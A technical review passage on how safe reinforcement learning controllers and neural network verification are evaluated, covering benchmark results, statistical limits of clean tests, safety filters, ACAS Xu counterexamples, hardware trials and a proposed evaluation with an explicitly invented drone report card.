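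| Task | SB-TRPO: average cost | SB-TRPO: clean episodes | SB-TRPO: reward | CPO: clean episodes | CPO: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Velocity | 0.0003 | 100% | 860 | 100% | 880 |
| Car Circle | 0.28 | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 0.87 | 98% | 49 | 99% | −3.8 |
| Point Push | 8.0 | 79% | 0.43 | 77% | −1.6 |
| Car Push | 14 | 71% | 0.53 | 93% | −1.4 |
| Point Goal | 18 | 68% | 2.4 | 86% | −1.5 |
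| Car Goal | 18 | 66% | 2.1 | 82% | −0.89 |

SB-TRPO gets close to zero cost on only the first three tasks. On Point Goal, its average cost of 18 is within the usual budget, but about a third of episodes contain a violation, and those episodes must have an average cost of around 56. CPO has more episodes without a violation there, but its negative reward suggests that its robot mostly drove away from the target, because the reward in Goal tasks is mainly for getting closer to it.

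Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method reaches the lowest possible cost in problems with finitely many states. The gap on the harder tasks shows that such a theorem implies little about a trained network, which learns from noisy estimates and a limited number of episodes.

CRAX has three difficulty levels for each of its eight tasks, and the same problem is easier to see at the harder levels. In the table, a method wins a task if it earns the most reward among the methods that stay within budget.

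| Method | Tasks within budget, levels 1, 2 and 3 | Tasks won, levels 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7, 8, 8 | 2, 0, 0 |
| P3O | 5, 6, 6 | 2, 3, 3 |
| FOCOPS | 6, 7, 7 | 1, 2, 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian looks safest because it stayed within the cost budget on every task at levels 2 and 3, but it did not have the best result on any of them. On the hardest Goal task it earned a reward of 7.0, while P3O earned 56.0 and also met the budget. In the Lift task, a six-legged robot has to walk without using some of its feet. At level 3, five constrained methods stayed within budget because their robots barely walked, and none earned more than 0.1. PPO, which ignored the restriction, earned 15.6 with a safety cost of 136.

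Some of the easier tasks can be completed within the budget without a safety mechanism. PPO, which has none, met the budget on two level 1 tasks and had the best result of any method on one level 2 task. A constrained method's success on such a task isn't evidence that its safety mechanism works.

FormulaOne may be the clearest example of how cost can mislead, because ranking the policies tested on it by cost would largely reward staying near the start. Tetteh and Fleming ran 1,000 test episodes with 20 policies, and none completed any of the route's seven stages. Across the six methods they compared, average cost was strongly correlated with distance travelled (0.98), though the two methods that travelled furthest account for much of that correlation.

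A better score would combine safety and progress. Wagner and colleagues report a "safe reward", which sets an episode's reward to zero if the episode contains any violation. A robot that stays still and one that moves recklessly both score badly, but the measure doesn't distinguish light contact from a serious crash.

### Violations during training

Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks originally focused on safety during training. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of *Safety Gym* said the aim was to develop agents that "respect safety constraints while training". Ray and colleagues expected RL to move from simulators to the real world, where mistakes made while learning do real harm. Wagner and colleagues instead assume that training happens in simulation, and measure only the final policy. Both positions are reasonable, but they require different tests, and most headline results are for the final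 policy.

Tomilin and colleagues measure both. If C is the average episode cost at some point in training, their cumulative violation is the average of

max(C − d, 0) / d

over the whole of training. A value of 1 means that the cost exceeded the budget by another full budget on average.

Of the four constrained methods compared this way, P3O learned fastest on average but violated its constraints the most, with the highest violation on seven of the eight level 1 tasks. On Humanoid Velocity, its final cost was 19.3, well within budget, but its average excess over the budget during training was more than 25. The final cost would therefore mislead someone planning to train a real robot.

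This measure also leaves out any cost within the budget. A method with a cost of exactly 25 in every 1,000-step episode would accumulate a total cost of 12.5 million over 500 million training steps, but a cumulative violation of zero. For training on hardware, the total cost would be more useful.

### How much a clean test proves

The calculation is the same as for sampled starting states. If a fraction p of episodes contain a violation, n independent episodes are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper limit on p:

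p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 200 clean episodes, the violation rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean episodes. This limit also holds only for the distribution of episodes in the test.

The limit calculated from test episodes also applies to only one trained policy, while papers usually make claims about a training method. Each training run starts from a different random seed and produces a different policy. If three runs all produce safe policies, the exact formula gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 63 percent on the share of future runs that would produce an unsafe one. The 3/n approximation is useless for so few runs. Ten safe runs lower the limit to 26 percent. Testing the original three policies for more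 episodes doesn't lower the 63 percent limit.

Results can differ sharply between runs of the same algorithm. Wagner and colleagues tested one algorithm on Hopper Velocity over five runs and found that an average of 60 percent of episodes were clean, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. A spread that large is possible only if some policies were clean nearly all the time, others almost never, and none close to the average.

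Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on each level 1 task to see how many runs a fair comparison needs. The 95 percent confidence interval extended about 90 percent of the mean on either side with two runs, 40 percent with three, and 22 percent with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower after three runs than after 20 because the first three happened to give similar results.

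Tetteh and Fleming tested replication directly by adding a frozen image-and-text model, CLIP, to PPO-Lagrangian. CLIP gave the car extra reward when the scene looked like descriptions of safe driving. They call an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100. On Bullet Safety Gym, they trained six policies per method and tested each for 200 episodes. The catastrophe rate was 13.2 percent without CLIP and 12.7 percent with it. Their 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of 3.1 percentage points to a rise of 1.9, so they detected no improvement, though a small one remains possible.

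Their results on MetaDrive, a driving simulator, depended on the setting:

| Setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% |

A paper that tested only the Hard setting would have reported a large safety improvement, and one that tested only the Easy setting would have reported serious harm. Even the Hard result is imprecise. When Tetteh and Fleming repeated the training with the same configuration, the catastrophe rate on the four seeds shared by both sets differed by 11.5 points, almost as much as the 12.2-point improvement. The improvement's interval excludes zero, so there is probably some effect, but part of it may come from less active driving. With CLIP, 28.6 percent of Hard episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2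 percent without it.

The choice of baseline also affected whether CLIP appeared to help. On FormulaOne, the version with CLIP had a catastrophe rate of 8.0 percent. That is lower than the 18.3 percent in one set of PPO-Lagrangian runs, but higher than the 2.5 percent in another set with more closely matched training settings.

Most papers test on a few tasks that their authors choose. *SafeDreamer* (2023) used five from Safety-Gymnasium, four of them with the Point robot, and changed the state representation to make learning easier, as earlier papers had done. The comparison is fair because all the experiments used the same settings, but it covers a small part of the benchmark. The choice of tasks can matter a lot. In CRAX, FOCOPS is the strongest method on Goal, Push and Reach, but among the weakest on several walking tasks. A useless method tried on eight tasks would also have about a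 34 percent chance of at least one result that looks significant at the 5 percent level.

Tuning can also change a ranking. With the default settings on Push, FOCOPS scored 50 and three other methods scored between 25 and 34. Changing one setting, which controls the size of policy updates, raised the other three to about 81.

### Filtering unsafe actions

A safety filter instead overrides unsafe commands before the robot carries them out. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this has to make the robot worse at its task, as many researchers had assumed.

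From some states, at least one sequence of commands can avoid failure forever. A perfect filter lets through every command that keeps the system in the set of all such states and changes every command that doesn't. Oh and colleagues prove that the system then never fails, even during training, and that a policy trained to be optimal with the filter gets as much reward as the best policy that is always safe. Because the filter removes only unsafe behaviour, every safe policy remains available, and an ordinary RL algorithm can maximise reward without a cost budget.

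The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in the safe set, and that the system's dynamics don't change. Computing the safe set exactly is practical only for systems with up to about six state variables, while Safety-Gymnasium's tasks supply more than 40 observations. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate which states are safe. A filter using this estimate reduced violations but didn't eliminate them.

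Their other filter simulates what would happen next:

1. Apply the proposed command in the simulator.
2. Continue with a fallback policy that tries to bring the car to a safe stop.
3. If the car stops safely within a fixed time, allow the command. Otherwise, use the fallback policy's command instead.

The car then always has a stopping plan that the filter has already checked. In five training runs on each of two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, this filter allowed no violations, and the policies earned at least as much reward as those of CPO and an unfiltered baseline. The theorem does not guarantee that reward, since a filter with an imperfect fallback policy may also block some safe commands.

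Zero violations here is much stronger evidence than in an ordinary test, because an argument covers every state the car can reach. But unlike CPO, the filter must be able to predict the car's motion and must have a state that is known to be safe forever. In these experiments, it could use a simulator of the same world the car was driving in, and a stopped car was safe because the walls and pillars never move. A stopped car wouldn't be safe in traffic, and a drone can't switch off its motors in mid-air. With a filter, safety depends on the accuracy of a model, as it does for the reachability proofs.

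### The case for simulated benchmarks

Simulators are still useful despite these problems. A simulated robot can crash repeatedly without hurting anyone, and the simulator records every violation. Different teams can also run their algorithms on the same task and count costs in the same way, which would be difficult and expensive with physical robots. Researchers who think a cost budget of 25 is too generous can set it to zero, as Wagner and colleagues did.

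Making tests repeatable takes some care. Tetteh and Fleming found that MetaDrive changed the traffic between tests of the same scenario and carried over information from one episode to the next, so they had to keep the traffic the same and start a new simulator for every episode. They couldn't reproduce a starting state on demand in Bullet Safety Gym, so they used more episodes instead.

Results can also carry over between simulators. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on a four-legged robot task, using closely matched versions in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. In both, the reward levelled off near 3,000 and the cost hovered around 25, but learning took about 1.0 million steps in one and 1.9 million in the other. This supports using either simulator to compare final policies on this task, but not to predict how much training a robot would need.

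Faster simulation makes the statistical problems easier to fix. CRAX runs on a graphics processor and simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium at its fastest. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one graphics processor and would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. At CRAX's top speed of about a million steps per second, simulating three million Goal episodes would take around 50 minutes. If none contained a violation, the violation rate per episode in the simulator would almost certainly be below one in a million. The rate on a physical robot would still depend on how closely its motion, sensors and surroundings match the simulation.

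## From a proved model to a working machine

The proofs and simulated tests described so far apply to models. A result carries over to a machine only if the specification covers the actual danger, the sensors behave as the model assumes, and the equations of motion are accurate enough. Researchers have tested these conditions on aircraft, small cars and drones, and each condition can fail.

### ACAS Xu with the aircraft included

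The ACAS Xu networks advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. They are standard benchmarks for open-loop tools, and the best of these tools now solve every instance. One of the original properties requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. It doesn't cover how far the aircraft then moves, or what the network advises a second later.

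Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, added the aircraft's motion. They assumed ideal conditions, with exact sensors, instant obedience to every command, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A collision in their model means coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. Their search works backwards from the collisions:

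1. Round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so the program only has to run it, however large it is.
2. Divide all possible collisions into small sets. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 sets.
3. For each set, compute where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and keep the states in which the network would have given the command that leads to the collision. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't yet active.
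4. If the search gets that far back, run the original network from that starting state without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, try a finer grid.

The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, the network commands a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, much as the original property requires, but the slow aircraft still collides. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range. However, an aircraft flying at 100 feet per second has at least 46 seconds before a head-on intruder arrives, and a strong turn would carry it 500 feet sideways in about 14 seconds. Better advice within the existing range would therefore be enough, at least in a head-on encounter.

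In a more worrying case, a tail chase, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turns it back. In another case, the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wraps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

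Random simulation could easily have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the two aircraft at the same altitude, and the batches averaged 17 collisions each. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average fell to 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had no collisions.

A proof that took 32 minutes established safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h), but it applies only if the system also rounds the network's inputs in flight. The original network can lead to a collision at 964 feet per second. The networks come from an early research prototype, not the deployed system, so these results aren't evidence of a fault in aircraft flying today. They do show that a tool can solve every ACAS Xu benchmark instance without establishing whether the networks prevent collisions.

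### A verified car in a real hallway

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified neural controllers for a small racing car and then drove it. The car follows hallways with right-angle turns. Its LiDAR, a laser scanner, measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in up to 1,081 directions, and the network converts these distances into steering commands.

For the proof, the researchers calculated each laser reading from the positions of the car and the walls. The car started anywhere in a 20-centimetre range and had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough for one turn. Their verifier, Verisig, spent about a tenth of its time on the network and most of it on the laser model, because a ray near a corner could hit more than one wall and the tool had to follow every possibility. With 21 rays, a complete proof took roughly 40 to 115 hours of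 computing. With 41 rays, Verisig finished 98 of the 100 pieces of the starting range, and with 61 it didn't finish.

Twelve controllers, all using 21 rays, were tested on the car. Verisig had proved seven of them safe. Verisig crashed or ran out of time on the other five, which doesn't mean that they are unsafe. Each controller made ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten in the unmodified hallway. A run was safe if the car didn't hit a wall. The table groups the controllers by the RL algorithm that trained them.

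| Training algorithm | Proved safe? | Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Yes | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG | No | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3 | Yes | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3 | No | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With the surfaces covered, 91 percent of the runs with proved controllers were safe, as were 90 percent of those with unproved ones. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving in this setting. The counts support a narrower conclusion, that the model was fairly accurate there, but they don't show that a proof made a crash less likely. The proved controllers also crashed six times in 70 runs, which a correct proof about an exact model would rule out. Ivanov and colleagues attribute these crashes to laser faults that remained even with the surfaces covered.

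The faults occur when a surface deflects a ray and the scanner registers open space where there is a wall. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), a later account of the experiment, gives metallic surfaces as an example. The training algorithm predicted crashes much better than the verification result did. In the unmodified hallway, the two proved DDPG controllers crashed in 18 of 20 runs, while the four unproved ones crashed in half of theirs.

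How hard a controller was to verify may have been related to how well it drove, though. Verisig could verify the TD3 controllers using starting pieces 0.5 centimetres wide but needed 0.2-centimetre pieces for the DDPG controllers, which suggests that the DDPG controllers' steering is more sensitive to small changes in the readings. All five controllers that passed with the wider pieces also drove well in the unmodified hallway. Since all five were trained with TD3, the experiment can't show whether ease of verification would predict safe driving more generally.

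Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulation. When they removed five rays around the turn, four of the controllers drove safely in 24, 51, 75 and 83 percent of runs. In the real hallway, the same controllers had driven safely in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten. But they couldn't train a controller that coped with the missing rays, so they had no robust controller to verify.

### What a proof over generated images covers

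Geometry predicts most laser readings well, but no simple formula predicts the picture a camera will take. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a generator network to produce the pictures instead. Their controller steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. The generator takes as input the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that account for other variation, such as which part of a painted dash is in view.

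The researchers joined the generator to the controller, which gave them a single network with four inputs instead of one that takes an image. They then divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the range of steering commands possible in each. By following the cells forward in time, they showed that if the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there, for every image the generator can produce.

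That set of images is much smaller than the set a real camera could take. The training images came from a flight simulator and covered 200 metres of one runway. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. The controller also works with very coarse images. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the original colour images measured 200 by 360 pixels, and shrinking them to 8 by 16 in greyscale, which reduces each image from 216,000 numbers to 128, helped to make verification tractable.

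The proof may not cover the training images. For a given position and heading, the generator has only two numbers left to vary, so it is unlikely to reproduce any particular image exactly. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. This distance is a good way to compare generators, but it isn't part of the safety proof. To extend the proof to the training images, they would have to show that the aircraft stays safe when the controller receives any image within that distance of a generated one.

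They also excluded part of the generator's input range after finding that it often produced images with visible flaws. This was reasonable, since a controller shouldn't fail verification because of images no camera would produce. But the proof then depends on someone's judgement of which images are realistic.

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) treat the camera and its image network as a sensor that reports the true position plus an error, which avoids modelling the images. They measure the error in sample runs, compute a bound that should hold for a whole run with 95 percent probability, and give this bound to a reachability tool. The tool doesn't have to analyse the image network, so the images can be large. Their test used images of 400 by 600 pixels in Mountain Car,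 a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill.

Because the error was much larger in some parts of the track than in others, the researchers computed a separate bound for each part. With seven parts, the reachable sets were about 21 percent narrower in total than with the best bounds that varied only over time, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48. The errors stayed within the bounds in 95.2 percent of 2,000 test runs. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 96 or so runs, though they weren't necessarily failures. The test images also had the same kind of blur as the images used to set the bounds. A different kind of blur, or a dirty lens, could produce larger errors and invalidate the 95 percent figure.

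### How much model error a certificate can absorb

Even with perfect sensors, the equations of motion are never exact. The mass on a spring from the discussion of certificates shows how much that error matters. Its equations are x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂, and the function V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² falls at the rate x₁² + x₂², so the mass can't leave the set where V ≤ 3.5.

Suppose the real system has an extra acceleration e that the model leaves out, so that x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂ + e. The slope of V with respect to x₂ is x₁ + 2x₂, which gives

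V′ = −(x₁² + x₂²) + (x₁ + 2x₂)e

At the state (1, 1), which is on the edge of the set, V′ = −2 + 3e.

- If e = 0.5, V′ is −0.5 and V still falls. The same is true along the whole edge. If r is the distance from the goal, V′ is at most −r² + 1.12r, and r is at least 1.39 everywhere on the edge.
- If e = 0.8, V′ is +0.4. V rises, and the mass leaves the set.

The smaller error preserves the safety guarantee but not the stability guarantee. With a constant e of 0.5, the mass comes to rest at x₁ = 0.5 instead of at the goal. A barrier function can tolerate some error because its condition only has to hold at the edge of the safe set, where V was falling quickly. Near the goal, V hardly falls, which is also why a proof about LSNC-ReLU's approximate quadrotor doesn't apply to the original equations there.

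*FastBridge* (Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter, 2026) derives the same kind of correction for drones. A safety filter often assumes that the drone can produce any commanded acceleration immediately, but the drone has to tilt first. The barrier function's true rate of change is therefore the predicted rate plus a correction, which is the function's slope with respect to velocity times the error in acceleration. In the paper's simulations, this error was small below 1 metre per second and grew rapidly at higher speeds.

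They then built a filter that uses the full equations of motion and always keeps a simulated plan for braking to a hover. The drone flew past obstacles four times without a collision, coming no closer than 17 centimetres. But on 2.8 percent of the control steps, it was in a state where the filter could not guarantee that the braking plan would work. The main causes were a delay of about 80 milliseconds and differences in how the motors responded. A safety margin around the obstacles absorbed the errors. The test was also fairly easy, since an external camera system measured the drone's position and an ordinary controller flew it rather than a neural network. Four flights without a collision are, alone, compatible with a collision rate of up to 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

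Larger changes in physical conditions can make a controller fail most of the time. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a learned controller that spins a reversing car through 180 degrees. The controller had a reported success rate of 90.11 percent on dry asphalt from a single starting condition. They ran 1,152 simulations with different weather, road friction and starting conditions. The car completed the turn in 215 of them, but in 20 of those it was still rotating or sliding too much for normal driving to resume, which left 195 acceptable runs, or 16.9 percent.

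The tests counted every combination of conditions equally, so that figure doesn't estimate how often the controller would fail on real roads. They also varied two of the controller's own settings, the speed at which it starts to steer and the angle at which it starts to straighten out, so changes in the road and weather don't explain the whole drop. Nobody had formally verified this controller, but a proof for dry asphalt would have left the same conditions untested.

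Chandra Shekar and colleagues also compared the simulator with a real Mini Cooper. The car's change of heading, sideways slip and speed-adjusted turning rate matched the simulation, but the forces and the roll angle didn't. Simulation could therefore support a claim about whether this car completes the turn, but not a claim that it won't roll over.

### Putting the errors into the proof

One remedy is to prove safety for every error up to a stated size. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, do this for a car on a straight road 6 metres wide with a changing crosswind. The wind shifts by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the car's previous, current and next distances from the centre of the road. The equations of motion give

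p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + c + w,

where c is the controller's output and w the shift in the wind. The controller doesn't know p₀ and p₁, only the sensor readings s₀ = p₀ + e₀ and s₁ = p₁ + e₁. A neural network verifier proves that c is always within 1.25 of s₀ − 2s₁, as long as both readings are within 3.25 of the centre. If r is the remaining difference, substituting for c gives

p₂ = e₀ − 2e₁ + r + w

The four terms are at most 0.25, 0.5, 1.25 and 1 in size, and r is strictly below its limit, so the car stays less than 3 metres from the centre. It is therefore still on the road, and the same argument applies at the next step, so the result has no time limit. Daggitt and colleagues checked this reasoning in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs.

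The limits add up to exactly half the width of the road, leaving no margin. If the sensor could be off by 0.26, the total would be 3.03 and the proof would fail. The limits also have to come from measurements of the real car, and a rare fault can far exceed them. On the racing car, a deflected laser ray could make a nearby wall look several metres further away.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) allows the car's reaction time and braking power to vary instead. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The paper uses it to prove that any controller whose decisions satisfy a certain formula avoids collisions on a single straight lane, however long the trip. In the paper's simplest example, a car at position p has to keep p above zero and can choose its velocity v directly.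 If it makes a new decision at least every T seconds, the formula is p + Tv > 0.

Engineers can use such a formula to override a network's unsafe commands during driving, restrict the network to safe choices, or verify it in advance. When Prebet and colleagues checked two networks trained for highway driving, they found many violations. They also found that the simulator used for training didn't match the written specification, so the networks had learned to drive under different rules from those in the proof.

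The proof still assumes that the car reacts within T seconds, that the other car stays within known limits on speed and acceleration, and that the brakes always achieve some minimum deceleration. Chandra Shekar and colleagues set road friction to 0.9 in clear weather and 0.6 in rain. With those values, the shortest possible stopping distance at 30 metres per second would rise from about 51 metres to 76. If an engineer chose the minimum deceleration for a dry road, the proof wouldn't apply in the rain.

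### Checking the certificate while the machine runs

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) postpones part of the proof until the machine is running. At regular intervals, a monitor observes the system's state, computes a region containing every state the system could soon reach, and verifies the certificate only in that region. If the check fails, the monitor warns early enough for a backup system to take over.

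This can save a lot of computation, because the number of grid points along a single known path doesn't grow exponentially with the number of state variables. But the monitor can only predict the path approximately, so it has to check a region around the path, and the saving depends on how tight the prediction is.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor never misses a violation if the predicted region always contains the system's true future, the verifier is exact, and each check finishes before the next observation. The prediction depends on a correct model or a valid bound on the model's error. Checks can also run late, as when the drone filter built by Tscholl and colleagues exceeded its 50-millisecond limit on 7 of 4,092 control steps. A warning helps only if the backup system can bring the machine to safety from where it is.

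Monitors can also reveal mistakes made before deployment. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot arm for catching space debris, with 20 formal requirements. Monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. The experiments also showed that limitations of the physical hardware interfered with some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

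### Evidence from deployed cars

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, supports its safety claims by counting crashes. In its published analyses, its cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than comparable human drivers. This evidence covers the whole machine on real roads, so it doesn't depend on a model of the car or its sensors. But an average over past driving can hide particular weaknesses. For example, a count of injury crashes wouldn't include a car driving into closed roadworks without hitting anything.

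## What evaluation would show progress toward verifying high-dimensional AI systems

Crashes can be counted only after a machine is in use, and today's benchmarks predict those counts poorly. A better evaluation could keep most of the existing tools, but it would need different tasks and a fuller record of each attempt. The table lists seven requirements and the fault each one addresses.

| Requirement | Fault it answers |
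|---|---|
| Raise the state dimension and change nothing else | Existing tasks differ in many ways at once, and several large systems split into small ones or contain idle variables |
| Fix the operating region in advance and report the share proved | Certificate methods choose their own region, and some reachability results cover a reduced starting set |
| Report computing and human tuning for every proof | The 33-second quadrotor proof followed years of work on settings |
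| Report every timeout, crash and failed training run | Proposers filter the instances, and "solved" mixes proofs with refutations |
| Let outsiders choose the tasks and hold some back | Tool developers propose benchmarks and vote on them, and a controller that does nothing would pass two |
| Plant known errors and require checkable proofs | A false "verified" earns points unless a rival refutes it |
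| Test on hardware, with predictions published first | Verified cars hit walls about as often as unverified ones |

### Changing only the dimension

The reachability competition's pendulum and quadrotor differ in dimension, but also in their equations, controllers, starting sets and time spans, so comparing their running times can't show how much of the difficulty comes from dimension alone.

The pendulum could supply a cleaner test. Take n copies of it, each with its own copy of the verified controller, and put all their angles and velocities into one list x of 2n numbers. Then give the tools the same system in new coordinates,

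z = Rx,

where R is a fixed rotation that mixes all the numbers. Each entry of z now depends on every pendulum. Physically nothing has changed, so the specification is true for every n. The organisers can also make a false version, by giving one pendulum the competition's older, larger starting set.

JuliaReach needed 12 boxes for one pendulum. For six pendulums, a tool that can undo the rotation would need 6 × 12 = 72 boxes, while one that can't might need up to 12⁶, or about 3 million.

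The evaluation would mainly measure how quickly proof time grows with the number of state variables. If a proof with m state variables takes about a·bᵐ seconds, the growth factor is b. With b = 2, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle about ten more variables in the same time, and with b = 1.5 it can handle about 17 more. Faster hardware and better code mostly reduce a, while progress on high-dimensional systems requires a smaller b.

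Rotated pendulums are artificial, and a developer who knew about the rotation could write a program to undo it. The evaluation would also need a family of systems whose parts physically affect one another, such as robot arms with increasing numbers of joints. Arms with more joints are harder to control, so the organisers couldn't hold everything except size constant. They could at least hold the margin constant by setting the safety limits so that the worst trajectory found in a long search always stays 10 percent inside them. They should also train several controllers at each size, since one lucky training run could hide the trend.

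### Recording what each proof covers and costs

Someone who will operate the machine should specify the region of starting states and the disturbances before anyone trains a controller. The score is then the share of that region that the tool proves safe under those disturbances. Volume alone is hard to interpret in 12 dimensions, so the organisers should also report the largest scaled copy of the region that lies entirely inside the part proved safe.

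Reports of the computing resources used should include memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard programs for bound propagation must keep their matrices on a single processor, and that graphics memory is their practical limit. They adapt two techniques that developers of large models use to spread training over several processors. The graphics processors available in VNN-COMP have 16 or 24 GB of memory, according to Ladner and colleagues. A tool that runs out of memory there scores zero, as does a tool whose bounds are too loose, but more memory would help only the first.

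The organisers could run each tool with its default settings, then again after its developers have tuned it and logged their hours. An engineer could then compare the two results to see how much the tool's performance depends on expert help.

Evaluators should fix the list of tasks and training runs in advance, so that nobody can improve a success rate by dropping failures. They should count proofs, counterexamples and undecided cases separately, and give a reason for each undecided case.

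### Tasks from outsiders, with some answers hidden

An engineer who needs a machine to work is likely to start from its hazards. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones for inspecting underground mines, which have no GPS. The hazards included flying too close to a surface and, at worst, starting a fire or causing an explosion. The engineers derived safety requirements from them and focused on ensuring that a drone could retrace its path and land after a failure such as a lost signal. None of the reachability competition's 12 benchmarks tests anything similar.

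Outsiders can write weak specifications too, so before accepting a task, the organisers should test it with a controller that does nothing and tighten the specification if that controller passes.

Developers would see examples from each family of tasks, but not the final networks, some of which would contain planted errors. By the same calculation as for clean test episodes, 59 planted errors would give a 95 percent chance of catching a tool that wrongly verifies 5 percent of false specifications at random. SoundnessBench's 46 false instances would give about a 90 percent chance. Real bugs aren't random, though, so the planted errors must cover every kind of operation that the tasks use.

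Planted errors can expose an unreliable tool, but confirming a particular verdict on a new controller takes a proof that a separate program can check. Until proof checkers can handle millions of boxes, organisers could require proofs for a random sample of the boxes and keep the sample secret until the tool has finished.

### Predictions before flights

A physical trial can test a proof even if nothing crashes. Before a drone's first take-off, engineers can publish the computed reachable set for each moment of the flight, then compare every logged state with the set for that moment, allowing for measurement error. A state outside its set means that the model or the assumed disturbances are wrong.

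At ten readings a second, 200 five-second flights would give 10,000 comparisons. Readings from the same flight aren't independent, so they count as fewer than 10,000 separate tests of safety, but they are still far more informative about the model than a count of 200 flights without a collision.

Finding out whether verified controllers crash less often than unverified ones takes many runs. If verification reduced the collision rate from 10 percent to 2 percent, engineers would need about 135 runs with each kind of controller to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Ivanov and colleagues had at most about half that many in each version of their hallway.

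### An illustrative report card

The drone in this example is imaginary, and all of the numbers are invented.

| Item | Illustrative entry for a 12-variable drone |
|---|---|
| Task | Stay within 1 m of a set point for 10 seconds; written by a warehouse operator |
| Starting region | Position ±0.4 m, velocity ±0.4 m/s, angles ±10°, turning rates ±0.5 rad/s; all 12 variables vary |
| Disturbances | Wind force up to 0.5 N, position error up to 1 cm, motor delay up to 80 ms |
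| Controller that does nothing | Fails, because the drone drifts away |
| Region proved, by volume | 41% proved, 2% in boxes with a counterexample, 57% undecided |
| Largest scaled copy proved | 80% of the width in every direction |
| Reasons for undecided boxes | Time limit for 49% of the region, memory for 8% |
| Other controllers | Nine more training runs, with 12% to 45% of the region proved |
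| Computing | 5,200 hours on one graphics processor, including failed attempts |
| Human tuning | 60 hours; default settings prove 3% of the region |
| Growth with dimension | Time triples with each added state variable, measured from 4 to 12 |
| Planted errors | 60 in total: 38 refuted, 22 undecided, none verified |
| Independent proof check | Passed for every proved box, in 900 processor-hours |
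| Flights | 200 from the proved region; no collisions, but 3 flights left the published sets |

The proof doesn't yet apply to the real drone because three flights left the published sets, though a press release could still describe the drone as verified and collision-free in 200 flights. If the logs showed a motor delay of 90 milliseconds, the engineers would have to raise the limit in the model and repeat the proof. The new proof would probably cover less than 41 percent of the region. The operator would also have to keep the drone out of the 2 percent with counterexamples, or ask for a new controller.

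A later team could improve several entries, but the growth factor would matter most for larger systems. Going from 12 variables to 20 multiplies the time by 6,561 if each added variable triples it, but by 256 if each one doubles it.

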